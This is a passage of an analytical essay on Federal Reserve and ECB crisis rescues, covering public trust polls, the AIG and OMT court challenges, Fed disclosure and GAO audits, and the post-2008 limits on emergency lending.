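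The gains were unequal from the start. Bank equity rose by an average of 8 per cent in the five most troubled countries and by about 1 per cent elsewhere. The Fed's two facilities for securities dealers served just 18 firms, while people who lost their jobs in the recession received help only indirectly. Bear Stearns's creditors got all their money back and Lehman's bondholders lost heavily, although both investment banks failed in the same year. Preventing a collapse can still benefit almost everyone, but people who already owned financial assets gained soonest and most visibly.

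### Avoided disasters and selected successes

Nobody can observe how the euro area would have fared without OMT, or the US economy without the Fed's loans. An event study can measure a fall in yields by comparing them before and after an announcement, but it can't measure the chance that Spain would have left the euro without OMT. Most of OMT's supposed benefit comes from having reduced that chance. If the chance was 50 per cent, OMT was extremely valuable, but if it was only 2 per cent, the harm to healthy firms matters much more.

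The closest comparison is Lehman Brothers, which the Fed did not save. US output then fell at an annual rate of 8.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2008. Blinder and Zandi treat the decision as a mistake and blame the panic largely on creditors no longer knowing which firms the government would support. But Lehman failed later in the crisis than Bear Stearns, which had been rescued, and seemed to be in worse condition. Some of the damage would have come even with a rescue, and the Bear rescue may have contributed to the shock by leading creditors to expect another.

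The other problem is that people discuss the London speech because it worked. A fair test of the ECB's judgement would also count its less famous decisions. In April and July 2011, it raised its main interest rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent because it feared inflation. The euro area went into recession later that year, and by December the ECB had reversed both increases. Only a year before it asked the public to trust its judgement with a new tool, the ECB had misjudged the economy while using its most familiar one, which nobody doubted it had the authority to use.

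The ECB's emergency loans to banks had disappointing results. In December 2011 and February 2012, banks borrowed more than €1,000 billion for three years, though part of this replaced earlier loans. The ECB wanted them to lend more to firms and households, but according to research that Krishnamurthy and colleagues summarise, French banks borrowed €153 billion and increased their lending by only about €15 billion. The announcement of the loans lowered Spanish government yields by around half a percentage point and had even less effect elsewhere. OMT lowered Spanish yields four times as much and cost nothing.

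OMT was still a success, but these other cases make it harder to argue that officials who were right in 2012 would be right the next time. Someone who considers only the famous rescues will overestimate how often bold action by central banks succeeds.

### Whether the public gave credit

If good results reliably won public support, the Fed should have become more popular as its borrowers repaid their loans. The opposite happened. The Gallup polling company asks Americans how much confidence they have that the Fed's chair will do or recommend the right thing for the economy. Financial Advisor reports these shares with a "great deal" or a "fair amount":

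| Date | Chair | Share with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Ben Bernanke | 39%, his lowest |
| 2014 | Janet Yellen | 37% |
| April 2020 | Jerome Powell | 58% |
| 2023 | Jerome Powell | 36%, the lowest since the question began in 2001 |

Bernanke's lowest rating came in 2012, the year the last Maiden Lane loan was repaid. Powell's high rating came in April 2020, a month after the first Covid lockdowns, when the Fed had just reopened its emergency facilities and nobody could yet know whether they would work. Confidence in the chair usually follows the state of the economy, which helps explain the low ratings in 2012 and 2023 but not the high one in April 2020, when the economy was collapsing. People may support whoever is in charge at the start of an emergency and later judge that person by how they themselves are doing.

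The Congressional Research Service sees the 2008 crisis as a turning point in the Fed's public image, probably in large part because of the emergency loans. Blinder and Zandi consider the rescue a resounding success but concede that the name of the Treasury's programme was still "political poison" seven years later.

Powell does better in more recent polls, at least compared with other public figures. Newser's *The Public Figure With Highest Approval May Be a Surprise* (2025) reports that 44 per cent of Americans approved of him in a Gallup poll that December, the highest rating among 13 public figures. In January 2026, YouGov (2026) found that Americans trusted him more than President Trump to set interest rates. But neither poll asked about emergency lending, and Powell is no longer chair. FOX 9 reported Kevin Warsh's swearing-in later that year.

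European surveys include separate questions about the EU, the ECB and the euro, and the answers differ. Schmidt reports from the EU's regular Eurobarometer surveys that trust in the EU fell from 57 per cent in 2007 to a low of 31 per cent between 2011 and 2014, and had recovered only to 43 per cent by 2019. It reached 52 per cent in spring 2025, the highest since 2007, according to the European Commission (2025). The London Weekly reports 51 per cent for 2026.

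Trust in the ECB also fell during the crisis. In 2013, the year after Draghi's pledge, more people in the EU distrusted the bank than trusted it. This suggests that saving the euro did not earn the ECB immediate public credit. But it does not prove that people objected to the pledge, since unemployment was very high and the ECB was also helping to oversee unpopular spending cuts in countries that had received rescue loans.

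Support for the euro is much higher than trust in either institution. It reached a record 83 per cent in the euro area in 2025, and the ECB (2025) found that the increase was broad-based. People can want to keep a currency without approving of how officials saved it or of the state of the economy. The European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026) found that only 33 per cent of people in the euro area thought their national economy was in good shape in spring 2026.

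Schmidt nevertheless concludes that the ECB's emergency measures were largely accepted because they worked. Her main evidence is that governments let the measures become normal and that the bank expanded them during the pandemic. This is good evidence about political leaders' views, but not about voters'. She also takes the fall in trust in the EU as a sign that the governments' own crisis policies failed. But the ECB was acting in the same years, and a survey question about the EU as a whole cannot show whether people blamed the governments or the ECB.

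Experiments can vary procedure and outcome separately. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended more on whether they liked the outcome than on how the decision was made. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg gave people in four countries different descriptions of international bodies. Descriptions of good procedures and of good performance both made people regard the bodies as more legitimate.

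Participants in such experiments learn the outcome, but voters after a financial rescue have to work it out for themselves. In the United States, they could see that unemployment had reached 10 per cent and that the banks had survived. Blinder and Zandi think the country avoided 16 per cent unemployment, but that figure comes from a model, and voters could not observe it.

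## What courts did when the interventions were challenged

Judges only had to decide whether the law allowed the rescues, while voters had to guess how the economy would have fared without them. Judges could also make officials testify and hand over documents. On 15 June 2015 an American judge found that the Fed had broken the law when it took AIG's shares. The next day the EU's highest court found that OMT was lawful. Both disputes continued after these rulings. How much the challengers achieved depended on who had the right to sue, how closely the judges examined the decision, how they ruled, and what they were willing to order.

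### AIG's shareholders win and receive nothing

In November 2011 Starr International, which had been one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. Starr's chairman, Maurice Greenberg, had run AIG until 2005. Nearly 275,000 other shareholders joined the suit. The shareholders accepted that the Fed could lend to AIG but objected to the stake of almost 80 per cent that the Fed demanded in return.

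Few other people could have sued over the Fed's rescues. Federal courts hear only people who have been injured themselves, so a taxpayer who thinks the government has exceeded its powers cannot sue on that ground alone. Posner doubts that the Maiden Lane companies were legal, but they did no obvious harm to any particular person, so probably nobody could have challenged them.

In the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler heard 36 witnesses over 37 days, including Paulson, Geithner and Bernanke. He interpreted section 13(3) himself instead of deferring to the Fed, and he made the government produce its legal advice. The day after the rescue, a lawyer at Davis Polk, the New York Fed's outside law firm, had written that the government was "on thin ice and they know it". In October 2008 Baxter had told Alvarez, "we agree that there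 is no power" for the Fed to hold AIG's shares. Both men later defended the rescue's legality in print. Their messages are less damning than they look, because much of the doubt was about whether the Fed could own the shares itself, and Alvarez thought the Treasury could take them.

Wheeler held that the law let the Fed charge only interest for an emergency loan. He found that the Fed could use its incidental powers to carry out a power Congress had granted, but not to add a new one. He also rejected the comparison of the shares to collateral, because a lender returns collateral when the borrower repays, and the government kept the shares. AIG's board had agreed to the terms, but he held that its consent did not entitle officials to demand something the law did not let them take.

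Wheeler nevertheless awarded no damages. Starr had to show what its shares would have been worth if the government had not acted, and he found that AIG would have gone bankrupt, leaving them worthless. Starr had based its claim on AIG's share price of $3.31 on 24 September 2008, but the Fed's $85 billion loan was holding that price up.

Whether the shareholders lost money depends on the comparison. Suppose that AIG was worth nothing without the loan and $10 billion with it. The old shareholders kept about a fifth, or $2 billion. They were $2 billion better off than in a bankruptcy, but $8 billion worse off than if the Fed had made the same loan without taking shares. Wheeler's choice to compare with bankruptcy is defensible, because the Fed had no duty to lend and might have refused to lend on gentler terms. But it means that the owners of a rescued firm can almost never prove a loss, however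 unlawful the terms. This troubled Wheeler, who warned that the government "often may ignore the conditions and restrictions of Section 13(3)" because it will never have to pay.

Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* described the decision as the first time a court had decisively rebuked one of the government's responses to the crisis. The decision stood for less than two years. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit set aside the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was correct. The court reasoned that when a company issues new shares on bad terms, the company is harmed directly and its shareholders only indirectly. The right to sue therefore belonged to AIG, whose board had refused to do so.

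Delaware law, which governed AIG as a Delaware corporation, makes an exception when a controlling shareholder has the company issue new shares to that shareholder. Starr argued that the government had controlled AIG because AIG had no other lender. The judges replied that bargaining power, even that of a lender of last resort, is not control.

One of the three judges, Evan Wallach, would also have held that the stake was lawful, because the statute lets a Reserve Bank decide how to secure a loan. That reasoning does not account for Wheeler's point that the government kept the shares after AIG had repaid. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018, so there is no binding decision on whether the Fed could take the stake.

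### German voters challenge an unused programme

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court lets many more people bring complaints. The constitution gives citizens the right to elect their parliament, the Bundestag, and the court reasons that this right loses its value if an EU body takes powers that the Bundestag never gave it. Any voter can therefore demand that the government and the Bundestag respond to a serious overreach. One complaint against OMT came from more than 11,000 people, according to the court's 2014 order. The judges admitted the complaints even though the ECB had not bought any bonds under the programme, as *The legality of outright monetary transactions (OMT)* points out.

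Only the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg (the EU Court) can annul an ECB decision. But the German court claims the power to stop German authorities, including the Bundesbank, from taking part in an EU measure that is ultra vires. In January 2014 it asked the EU Court whether OMT was legal. This was the first case it had ever referred there, according to Wendel's *Exceeding judicial competence in the name of democracy*.

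*Principal proceedings ESM/ECB* (2014) says that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can find an EU body's act ultra vires only if the body manifestly exceeded its powers in a way that significantly shifts power away from the member states. The judges gave little weight to the ECB's own account of its purpose, even though this test sounds lenient. By six votes to two, they were inclined to find OMT ultra vires. They thought its immediate aim was to narrow the gaps between countries' bond yields, which they considered economic policy. They also thought it would help only selected states and do the work of the ESM without the same parliamentary control.

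The judges rejected Draghi's argument about transmission for much the same reason the Bundesbank had. They said that accepting it would let the ECB buy a state's bonds whenever its credit rating fell.

The judges did suggest that the programme might be lawful if the ECB refused to accept cuts in the debt it held, did not buy unlimited amounts, and interfered with market prices as little as possible. The limit on purchases threatened the promise that had ended the panic. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the ECB had told it that about €524 billion of Spanish, Italian, Irish and Portuguese bonds would have qualified in December 2012. The ECB did not intend to buy them all, but for tactical reasons it would not publish the amount it had in mind. Publishing it might have reassured the judges, but investors would then have known when the ECB would stop buying.

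Judge Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff dissented because she thought the court should not have heard the case. The government and the Bundestag could respond to an overreach in many ways, from expressing disapproval to leaving the euro, and no legal rule determined which they should choose. She therefore considered the choice political, and called it "an anomaly of questionable democratic character" for a few judges to decide such a matter. The other dissenter, Judge Michael Gerhardt, asked how an overreach could be "manifest" if it took a long investigation to find it. The Bundestag could have criticised OMT or threatened to sue, and he regarded its decision to do neither as a policy choice by the parliamentary majority.

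De Boer and van 't Klooster reject Gerhardt's inference that the Bundestag's silence meant consent. They argue that silence comes without open debate and leaves voters with no clear decision for which to hold politicians responsible. Their objection is persuasive about consent, but it does not answer Lübbe-Wolff's point that the Bundestag's failure to decide did not give judges the authority to decide for it.

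The EU Court answered in June 2015 in *Gauweiler*, named after one of the complainants, the conservative politician Peter Gauweiler. It allowed the ECB broad discretion because the bank had to make technical choices and complex forecasts. The judges looked for obvious errors and checked that the ECB had examined the relevant facts and given adequate reasons. They held that OMT was monetary policy and that the ECB could buy government bonds from investors.

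The judges did accept one of the critics' main objections, that a bank sure of selling its new bonds on to the ECB could act as a go-between for a forbidden loan. The ECB therefore had to build in safeguards. In June 2016 the German court accepted the judgment and stated more explicitly what it took those safeguards to be. The Bundesbank could take part in OMT only under conditions that included the following:

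- The central banks limit the volume of purchases from the outset.
- They wait for a minimum period, fixed in advance, between a government's sale of a bond and their purchase.
- They buy only the bonds of states that can still borrow in the market.
- They hold bonds until the government repays them only in exceptional cases.
- They stop buying, and sell what they hold, when the intervention is no longer necessary.

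The first condition is hard to reconcile with the ECB's statement that the programme had no limit set in advance, though an unpublished limit might satisfy the condition. The complainants got no other remedy, and nobody has tested the conditions in practice.

### The ruling of May 2020

In 2015 the ECB began buying government bonds on a large scale because its interest rate was near zero and inflation was below its 2 per cent target. Voters again complained to the German court. They included Heinrich Weiss, a former head of Germany's main industry federation, and Bernd Lucke, one of the first leaders of the right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland. The German court again asked the EU Court for its view.

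In December 2018 the EU Court upheld the programme in its *Weiss* judgment. The court applied a proportionality test, which compares a measure's means with its aim. It asked whether the purchases could raise inflation, whether a milder measure would have been enough, and how the ECB had dealt with the risk of losses. It did not weigh the programme's wider effects on savers, banks or house prices.

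On 5 May 2020 the German court refused to follow this judgment. It thought a proportionality test was "meaningless" if it left out those wider effects. It reasoned that a programme that barely raised inflation but greatly changed the economy would be economic policy, whatever its stated aim. It declared both the EU Court's judgment and the ECB's programme ultra vires.

The judges ruled against the ECB because they found no evidence that it had weighed its inflation target against the programme's economic effects, not because they found that the programme did more harm than good. They worried, for example, that cheap borrowing would discourage governments from reforming, keep failing companies alive and push up share and property prices. De Boer and van 't Klooster point out that the ECB had discussed such effects publicly for years. In February 2020 Isabel Schnabel, a member of its board,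 discussed them in a speech to a legal society in Karlsruhe, where the court sits.

The court gave the ECB three months to adopt a new decision showing that the programme's economic effects were proportionate to its aim. Otherwise the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part. This was difficult for the ECB, which answers to the EU Court and could not accept orders from a national one.

In June 2020 the ECB's Governing Council discussed whether the purchases were proportionate, and the published account records broad agreement that the benefits outweighed the side effects. The ECB also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and the Bundestag. In July the Bundestag voted that this met the court's demand, and the Bundesbank kept buying.

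In April 2021 the German court rejected a request to enforce its ruling more strictly. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany that June for defying the EU Court, and dropped them in December after the German government formally recognised the EU Court's authority and promised to try to prevent another such ruling. The case never forced the Bundesbank to sell any bonds, and the two courts never agreed on which of them has the final say.

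### Unelected bankers or unelected judges

De Boer and van 't Klooster argue that neither court could have solved the underlying problem. The EU Court's lenient review leaves the authorization gap open and lets the ECB keep making the choices. Strict review gives those choices to judges, who are also unelected. A court that decides whether higher inflation is worth a loss to savers is making monetary policy, and judges know less about that than central bankers do.

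The German proceedings also show how a lawsuit can distort the choice. The programme affected everyone in the euro area, but a German court judged it. De Boer and van 't Klooster report that the court's expert witnesses were mainly conservative German economists and representatives of German banks and insurers. The judges then emphasised the harm to savers and pensioners and neglected benefits of low interest rates such as more jobs.

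The dilemma is weaker in the AIG case. Wheeler had to decide whether a power to lend at interest included a power to take shares, which is the kind of question judges routinely answer. He did not have to decide whether rescuing AIG was good policy. Strict review is easiest to defend when a statute sets a real limit, even a disputed one, because a mandate that gives no guidance leaves judges little law to apply.

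Even then, review can do some good without putting judges in charge, because it can make officials explain themselves. In the June 2020 account, officials acknowledged that people might give "different weights" to the benefits and side effects of bond purchases, thereby admitting that the decision was not purely technical. Wheeler's trial produced sworn testimony and more than 1,600 exhibits, so the public learned what the Fed's lawyers had thought at the time. The German ruling also led the Bundestag to vote on whether the ECB's reasons were good enough. De Boer and van 't Klooster agree that such explanations improve accountability, but add that a better explanation does not make a decision democratic.

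Conditions set in one case can also constrain the next programme. In *Weiss*, the EU Court applied the *Gauweiler* safeguards again, this time to purchases the ECB had actually made. But such conditions may not hold in an emergency. When the ECB announced a new bond programme in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, it called the limits on its purchases "self-imposed" and reserved the right to revise them as far as the risks required. It dropped its cap on how much of one state's debt it could hold, and included Greek bonds, whose credit rating had been too low for the earlier programme.

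De Boer and van 't Klooster would rather have elected politicians fill the gap, and they think the EU could do much of this without changing its treaties. National governments could together define more precisely which purchases count as forbidden financing, and with the European Parliament they could also amend the list of instruments the ECB may use. Judges could then enforce rules that elected politicians had set.

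### Whether a court could have acted in time

The first judgments on legality came years after the decisions:

| Measure | Decision | First judgment on legality | Situation by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking AIG's shares | September 2008 | June 2015 | AIG had repaid the loan and the government had sold the shares |
| OMT | September 2012 | June 2015 | The panic was over and the ECB had bought nothing |
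| Large-scale bond purchases | March 2015 | December 2018 | The ECB had bought about €2,000 billion of bonds |

A court can act faster by issuing an injunction, an order that stops someone from acting until it decides the case. An injunction against the AIG loan would hardly have been possible in September 2008. The company needed cash within a day, and the public did not know all the important terms until 24 September, eight days after the Fed approved the loan. Stopping the loan even briefly would have bankrupted AIG, and a later ruling in the Fed's favour could not have undone that.

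AIG did not issue the shares until 2009, so a judge could in principle have let the loan go ahead and frozen the transfer of the shares. A Davis Polk lawyer testified that the shareholders had no basis for an injunction. The Fed might also have threatened to stop lending, though it had strong reasons not to let AIG fail. Still, a court can sometimes let the urgent part of a rescue proceed and pause the part that can wait, which would protect shareholders more than a trial that begins six years later.

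The German court had an early chance to obstruct OMT. On 12 September 2012, six days after the ECB published the terms, it decided whether Germany could ratify the treaty creating the ESM while lawsuits continued. It allowed ratification, with conditions. A refusal would have kept the new fund from starting and left OMT dependent on the fund's temporary predecessor. It might also have frightened investors, and OMT could work only if they believed the ECB's promise. For the same reason, the judges could have damaged the programme that autumn just by expressing the doubts they published in January 2014, when the panic had eased.

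Even the judges who reviewed the ECB most strictly avoided stopping a rescue in progress. In May 2020 they allowed the three-month delay and said their ruling did not cover the new pandemic programme. Their restraint is understandable. Wheeler needed a 37-day trial to judge the terms of one loan, while a judge who must rule within hours knows no more than the officials do about whether a firm or a state is solvent, and could cause the collapse with a wrong order.

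## Disclosure, audits and new limits after the crisis

The lawsuits left the rescues in place, but others could also hold the central banks to account. A news agency and the US Congress made the Fed name its borrowers, and Congress then rewrote the clause the Fed had stretched. The ECB answered to the European Parliament, which had much less power over it than Congress had over the Fed.

### Naming the borrowers

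During the crisis the Fed published how much it was lending but kept most borrowers' names secret. In May 2008 Mark Pittman, a Bloomberg reporter, asked for the names under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to government records unless an exemption applies. The Fed did not release them, and Bloomberg sued that November.

The Fed argued that the borrowers' names were confidential business information, and that publishing them could start runs and make banks afraid to borrow in the next panic. The fear had some basis. Armantier and colleagues (2015), in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, found that to avoid looking weak, banks paid about 0.44 percentage points more to borrow elsewhere than at the discount window, the Fed's ordinary lending facility for banks. That is about $4.4 million in extra interest on $1 billion borrowed for a year.

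A federal appeals court ruled for Bloomberg in March 2010. The exemption covers information the government obtains from someone else, and the judges held that the Fed's own loans did not qualify. They said that if the Fed thought secrecy was good policy, it should ask Congress for it. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by a group of large banks, and in March 2011 the Fed handed over about 29,000 pages.

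By then Congress had forced a larger disclosure. In May 2010 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for an amendment by Senator Bernie Sanders requiring it, and the amendment became part of the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's main financial reform law. On 1 December 2010 the Fed published details of more than 21,000 transactions. They showed that foreign banks had borrowed heavily, and that General Electric, McDonald's and Harley-Davidson had sold short-term debt to the Commercial Paper Funding Facility.

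No run followed either release, which is good evidence that borrowers' names can safely be published two years after a panic, but doesn't show that the Fed could have safely published them in October 2008. Congress compromised in the Dodd-Frank Act by requiring delayed disclosure. The Fed must now name emergency borrowers within a year of closing a facility, and discount window users after about two years.

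### What the auditors found

Dodd-Frank also ordered a one-time audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011) reported no losses on the programmes that had closed, and earlier audits had found no significant problems in their accounts. GAO criticised how the Reserve Banks, mainly the New York Fed, had chosen contractors, handled conflicts of interest and recorded their decisions.

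The Reserve Banks awarded 103 contracts worth $659.4 million between 2008 and 2010, most of them without competition, including eight of the ten largest. The main reason was urgency, and the New York Fed had followed its own policy. But an emergency that lasts a few weeks does not justify years of work without competing bids, so GAO recommended limiting noncompetitive contracts to the period of urgency.

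The New York Fed's conflict-of-interest rules had not kept up with its new role. They did not specifically stop employees from investing in some of the nonbanks receiving emergency help. The bank required its contractors to separate staff who might have conflicting duties, but in some cases it did not check compliance on site until a year into the contract.

GAO also found that the Fed had not fully documented why it gave some borrowers special treatment. For example, it lent up to $41 billion to affiliates of four securities dealers. In 2009 the New York Fed let one company keep using the Commercial Paper Funding Facility after a rule change had probably made it ineligible. Staff said they had consulted the Board in Washington, but they kept no record of it.

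The most serious finding for the Fed's legal defence was that neither the Board nor the New York Fed had tracked how much all the programmes together might lose if the economy got much worse. The Fed's lawyers said it could lend only if it reasonably expected repayment. Officials had made that judgement one programme at a time, although a deeper recession would have hurt all the programmes at once.

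A companion GAO audit examined the boards of the regional Reserve Banks, which by law include commercial bankers. *GAO raises serious concerns about conflicts of interest*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that at least 18 current and former directors had ties to institutions that used the emergency programmes. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was a director of the New York Fed when it financed his bank's purchase of Bear Stearns. GAO found that such ties can create the appearance of a conflict even where none exists, and that directors had only a limited role in supervising banks. Appearances matter because careful procedure is one of the few things an unelected body can offer the public until the results of its actions are known.

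Disclosure also produced a misleading number. Sanders announced that the audit had revealed $16 trillion in secret loans, but that total counts every renewal of a short loan as new lending. A dealer that borrowed $10 billion overnight and renewed the loan 100 times would add about $1 trillion to the total without ever owing more than $10 billion. GAO also gave totals adjusted for the length of the loans, and reported that the amount owed by all borrowers peaked at a little over $1 trillion. This is higher than the $710 billion peak under section 13(3) because it includes programmes that used the Fed's ordinary powers.

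### How Congress rewrote section 13(3)

Dodd-Frank changed the emergency clause in five main ways:

- The Fed may lend only through a programme with "broad-based eligibility". A programme to take assets off one particular company's books does not qualify.
- The purpose must be to provide liquidity to the financial system and not to aid a failing financial company.
- Insolvent firms may not borrow, and the security must be sufficient to protect taxpayers from losses.
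- The Treasury Secretary must approve each programme in advance.
- The Fed must report to two congressional committees within seven days, giving its reasons, the borrowers, the amounts and the terms, and then update them every 30 days. It can ask that only the committees' leaders see the names.

The table applies these rules to what the Fed did in 2008:

| Action in 2008 | Would the clause allow it now? |
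|---|---|
| Overnight loan to Bear Stearns through JPMorgan | No, it helped a single firm |
| Maiden Lane | No, it took assets off a single firm's books |
| Credit line for AIG | No, it helped a single firm |
| Loan commitment to Citigroup | No, it helped a single firm |
| Facilities for securities dealers and commercial paper | Probably, with the Treasury's approval |

Congress left the Fed to write the detailed rules, which took until 2015. Verret, a law professor who oversaw the Fed's rulemaking on behalf of a House committee, argues in *Sue the Fed* that the Fed used the rules to keep much of its discretion. Under the final version, a programme counts as broad-based if at least five firms are eligible, even if only one borrows. The first draft defined an insolvent firm as one already in bankruptcy, which would have let the Fed lend to a hopeless firm the day before it filed for bankruptcy.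 After criticism, the Fed widened the definition to include firms that were failing to pay their debts as they came due, a change Verret commends.

The new law can be read as a democratic correction. Congress had delegated the power, disliked how the Fed used it, and changed the terms by ordinary legislation. It banned rescues of single firms, which most people resent, but still allowed lending to whole markets, which most people defend. It also gave the government a procedure it had lacked in 2008 for winding up a failing financial company outside the bankruptcy courts. If the company objects, a judge has 24 hours to review the decision. That is a much faster check than the courts provided for AIG, though a judge can examine little in a day.

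Some critics think Congress weakened the lender of last resort. Eric Posner, who doubts that the 2008 deals were legal, thinks Congress should have given the Fed broader powers, including the power to buy assets. A panic often starts at one firm, and a central bank that must wait until five firms need help may have to let it spread first. The Fed must also get the Treasury's approval, which a politician may refuse for electoral reasons. Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson have also complained that Congress took away tools they had used.

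The Fed's later leaders accepted the new limits but opposed further ones. The House of Representatives twice passed bills to tighten section 13(3) again, but neither became law. The Congressional Research Service reports that Janet Yellen, then Fed chair, said such restrictions would "essentially repeal" what remained of the Fed's ability to act in a crisis.

Both readings have merit, because they concern different risks. The ban on rescuing single firms makes it less likely that officials will favour one company, but more likely that a company's failure will start a wider panic. How much harm the ban does depends on whether the procedure for winding up firms works, and the government did not use that procedure in either of the next two crises.

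### The new limits in 2020 and 2023

When the pandemic froze financial markets in March 2020, the Fed opened six facilities under section 13(3) within two weeks. Four revived or closely resembled those of 2008, and two new ones would buy the bonds of large companies. The Treasury Secretary approved all six and pledged $10 billion against losses on each except the one for securities dealers. Congress then voted $454 billion to support further lending, and the Fed added programmes for mid-sized businesses, states and cities.

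In 2020 the Fed obeyed the ban on single-firm rescues, and Verret concedes that the systematic breaches he finds in 2008 did not recur. The Fed also tried to exclude firms and cities that were in trouble before the virus. For instance, a city could use the municipal facility only if it had an investment-grade credit rating on 8 April 2020, which ruled out Detroit.

Other limits had less effect. The Fed's own rules require a penalty rate on emergency loans, but it charged securities dealers 0.25 per cent, the same rate banks paid at the discount window. Verret also cites the legal scholar Lev Menand, who argues that ten of the programmes did not meet the requirement to provide liquidity to the financial system, because they lent mainly to borrowers outside finance. The Fed could answer that a frozen bond market is part of the financial system, whoever issues the bonds, but under that reading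 the requirement would exclude very little.

The requirement to protect taxpayers was also weaker than it sounds. If the Treasury puts $10 billion into a facility and the Fed lends it $90 billion, the Fed loses nothing until the assets have fallen by 10 per cent, but taxpayers lose from the first dollar because the Treasury's money is theirs. The Fed also has no power to buy corporate bonds directly, so it lent to a special purpose vehicle that bought them. Posner had objected to this method in the Maiden Lane deals, and Dodd-Frank did not ban it.

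The need for approval by an elected government limited the Fed in practice. In November 2020 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend the programmes that relied on the money from Congress. The Fed said publicly that it would prefer to keep them open, but closed them at the end of the year. Congress took back $429 billion of the money that December.

The bank failures of 2023 were a harder test. Silicon Valley Bank had put depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day. That weekend the Fed announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered loans of up to a year to any bank with eligible collateral.

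The programme formally met the conditions. Thousands of banks were eligible, and the Treasury approved it and pledged $25 billion against losses. But the Fed valued the collateral at face value instead of market value. A bank could borrow $100 against bonds that would repay $100 at maturity but were worth $85 that day. If the bank then failed, the Fed would have to claim the missing $15 from its other assets. Some banks passed the legal test of solvency because they were still paying their bills, but might have failed an economic test that valued their bonds at market prices.

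The loans were also cheap. By early 2024 a bank could borrow from the programme at about 4.9 per cent and deposit the money at the Fed at 5.4 per cent, making a risk-free profit of $5 million a year on each $1 billion. The Fed raised the lending rate that January and stopped making new loans in March. Borrowing had peaked at about $168 billion.

Dodd-Frank, passed in 2010, also left officials able to rescue the depositors of particular banks. They used a separate law on deposit insurance to protect all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit, but did not protect the banks' shareholders. That law required two-thirds votes at both the insurer and the Fed, and a decision by the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the president, so an elected official was publicly associated with the rescue.

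### Limits that nobody can enforce

Verret mainly argues that the limits do not constrain the Fed because nobody can sue to enforce them. He thinks the Fed broke section 13(3) in 2008 without penalty, and expects it to ignore the new conditions whenever it thinks a rescue is worth the criticism. He proposes a private right of action, which would let individuals and organisations sue the Fed over emergency loans to nonbanks.

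Verret's most interesting evidence is that Congress left section 13(3) alone in the emergency law of March 2020, even though that law suspended limits that had bound the deposit insurer and the Treasury since the last crisis. He infers that the Fed never asked for relief because it thought its own limits had no force. He allows for a kinder interpretation, that the limits worked by pushing requests for individual rescues towards Congress. Congress offered the aircraft maker Boeing money on such strict terms that, as of mid-May, the company had refused it.

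Boeing could afford to refuse because it had just borrowed $25 billion from private investors. The bond market had recovered partly because the Fed had promised to buy corporate bonds. Boeing may therefore have benefited from the Fed without borrowing from it, and a ban on lending to single firms cannot prevent this kind of indirect benefit.

Verret overstates his case when he writes that the finding against the Fed over AIG's shares survived on appeal. The appeals court set it aside. Since 2010, the Fed has also obeyed the most concrete limits. It made no loan designed for one firm, got the Treasury's signature, and closed programmes when the Treasury withdrew support. Vague conditions, such as adequate security and a penalty rate, affected it much less. This suggests that clear wording and another official's veto can bind a central bank even without lawsuits.

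Under his proposal, a pending lawsuit could also make investors doubt that an emergency facility will last. A right to sue for damages afterwards would avoid this, but the AIG case showed how hard it is to prove a loss from a rescue. The legal scholar Kathryn Judge puts more trust in soft constraints such as a central bank's concern for its reputation. Verret replies that these are weakest in an emergency, when officials are most willing to accept criticism. His objection is fair, but officials who expect to leave office before a court rules may not fear a lawsuit much more than criticism.

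Audits are a milder form of enforcement, but they come late. POGO's *Three takeaway lessons from GAO audit of Federal Reserve* notes that GAO cannot publish later audits of emergency lending until a year after the lending facility closes.

### What the European Parliament can demand of the ECB

The ECB's president appears before the European Parliament's economic committee about four times a year, in hearings called the Monetary Dialogue. The president also presents an annual report, and the Parliament votes on a resolution about it. Members can send written questions, and the bank publishes its answers. In 2023 the two institutions set out these practices in an exchange of letters.

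The Parliament can use the hearings to make the ECB explain itself in public, but it cannot tell the bank what to do. National leaders choose the bank's president and only have to consult the Parliament, which cannot dismiss anyone on the bank's board. The Parliament also cannot change the bank's mandate, whereas Congress was able to change section 13(3) in 2010. The EU's auditors may examine only how efficiently the bank runs its operations, so they could not have conducted an audit as broad as the GAO's.

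The Parliament's one strong power is to ask the EU Court to annul an ECB decision. Unlike AIG's shareholders, it would not have to show that it had suffered a loss. It never used this power against OMT or the bond purchases that followed, and German voters challenged them instead. Many members supported the ECB, so we can learn little from the Parliament's restraint about whether its oversight would work against a rescue it opposed.

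Outsiders had less success in forcing disclosure in Europe than in the United States. Bloomberg also sued the ECB, for two internal papers on how Greece had used derivatives to hide its debts. In November 2012 an EU court upheld the bank's refusal, accepting that publication could have harmed economic policy. In November 2010 the ECB had written to Ireland's finance minister that it would support emergency lending to Irish banks only if his government applied for a rescue programme. It kept the letter secret for four years, until after the programme had ended. Irish voters therefore lived through the programme without seeing the terms on which the bank had pressed their government to accept it.

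### From OMT to general bond buying

OMT remained unused, but the ECB went on to buy government bonds on a scale that few people expected in 2012:

| Programme | Announced | Limit on size | Condition for the state | Bonds bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMT | September 2012 | None set in advance | A programme with the ESM | None |
| Public sector purchases | January 2015 | Monthly targets and a cap of a third of a state's debt | A sufficient credit rating | More than €2,000 billion |
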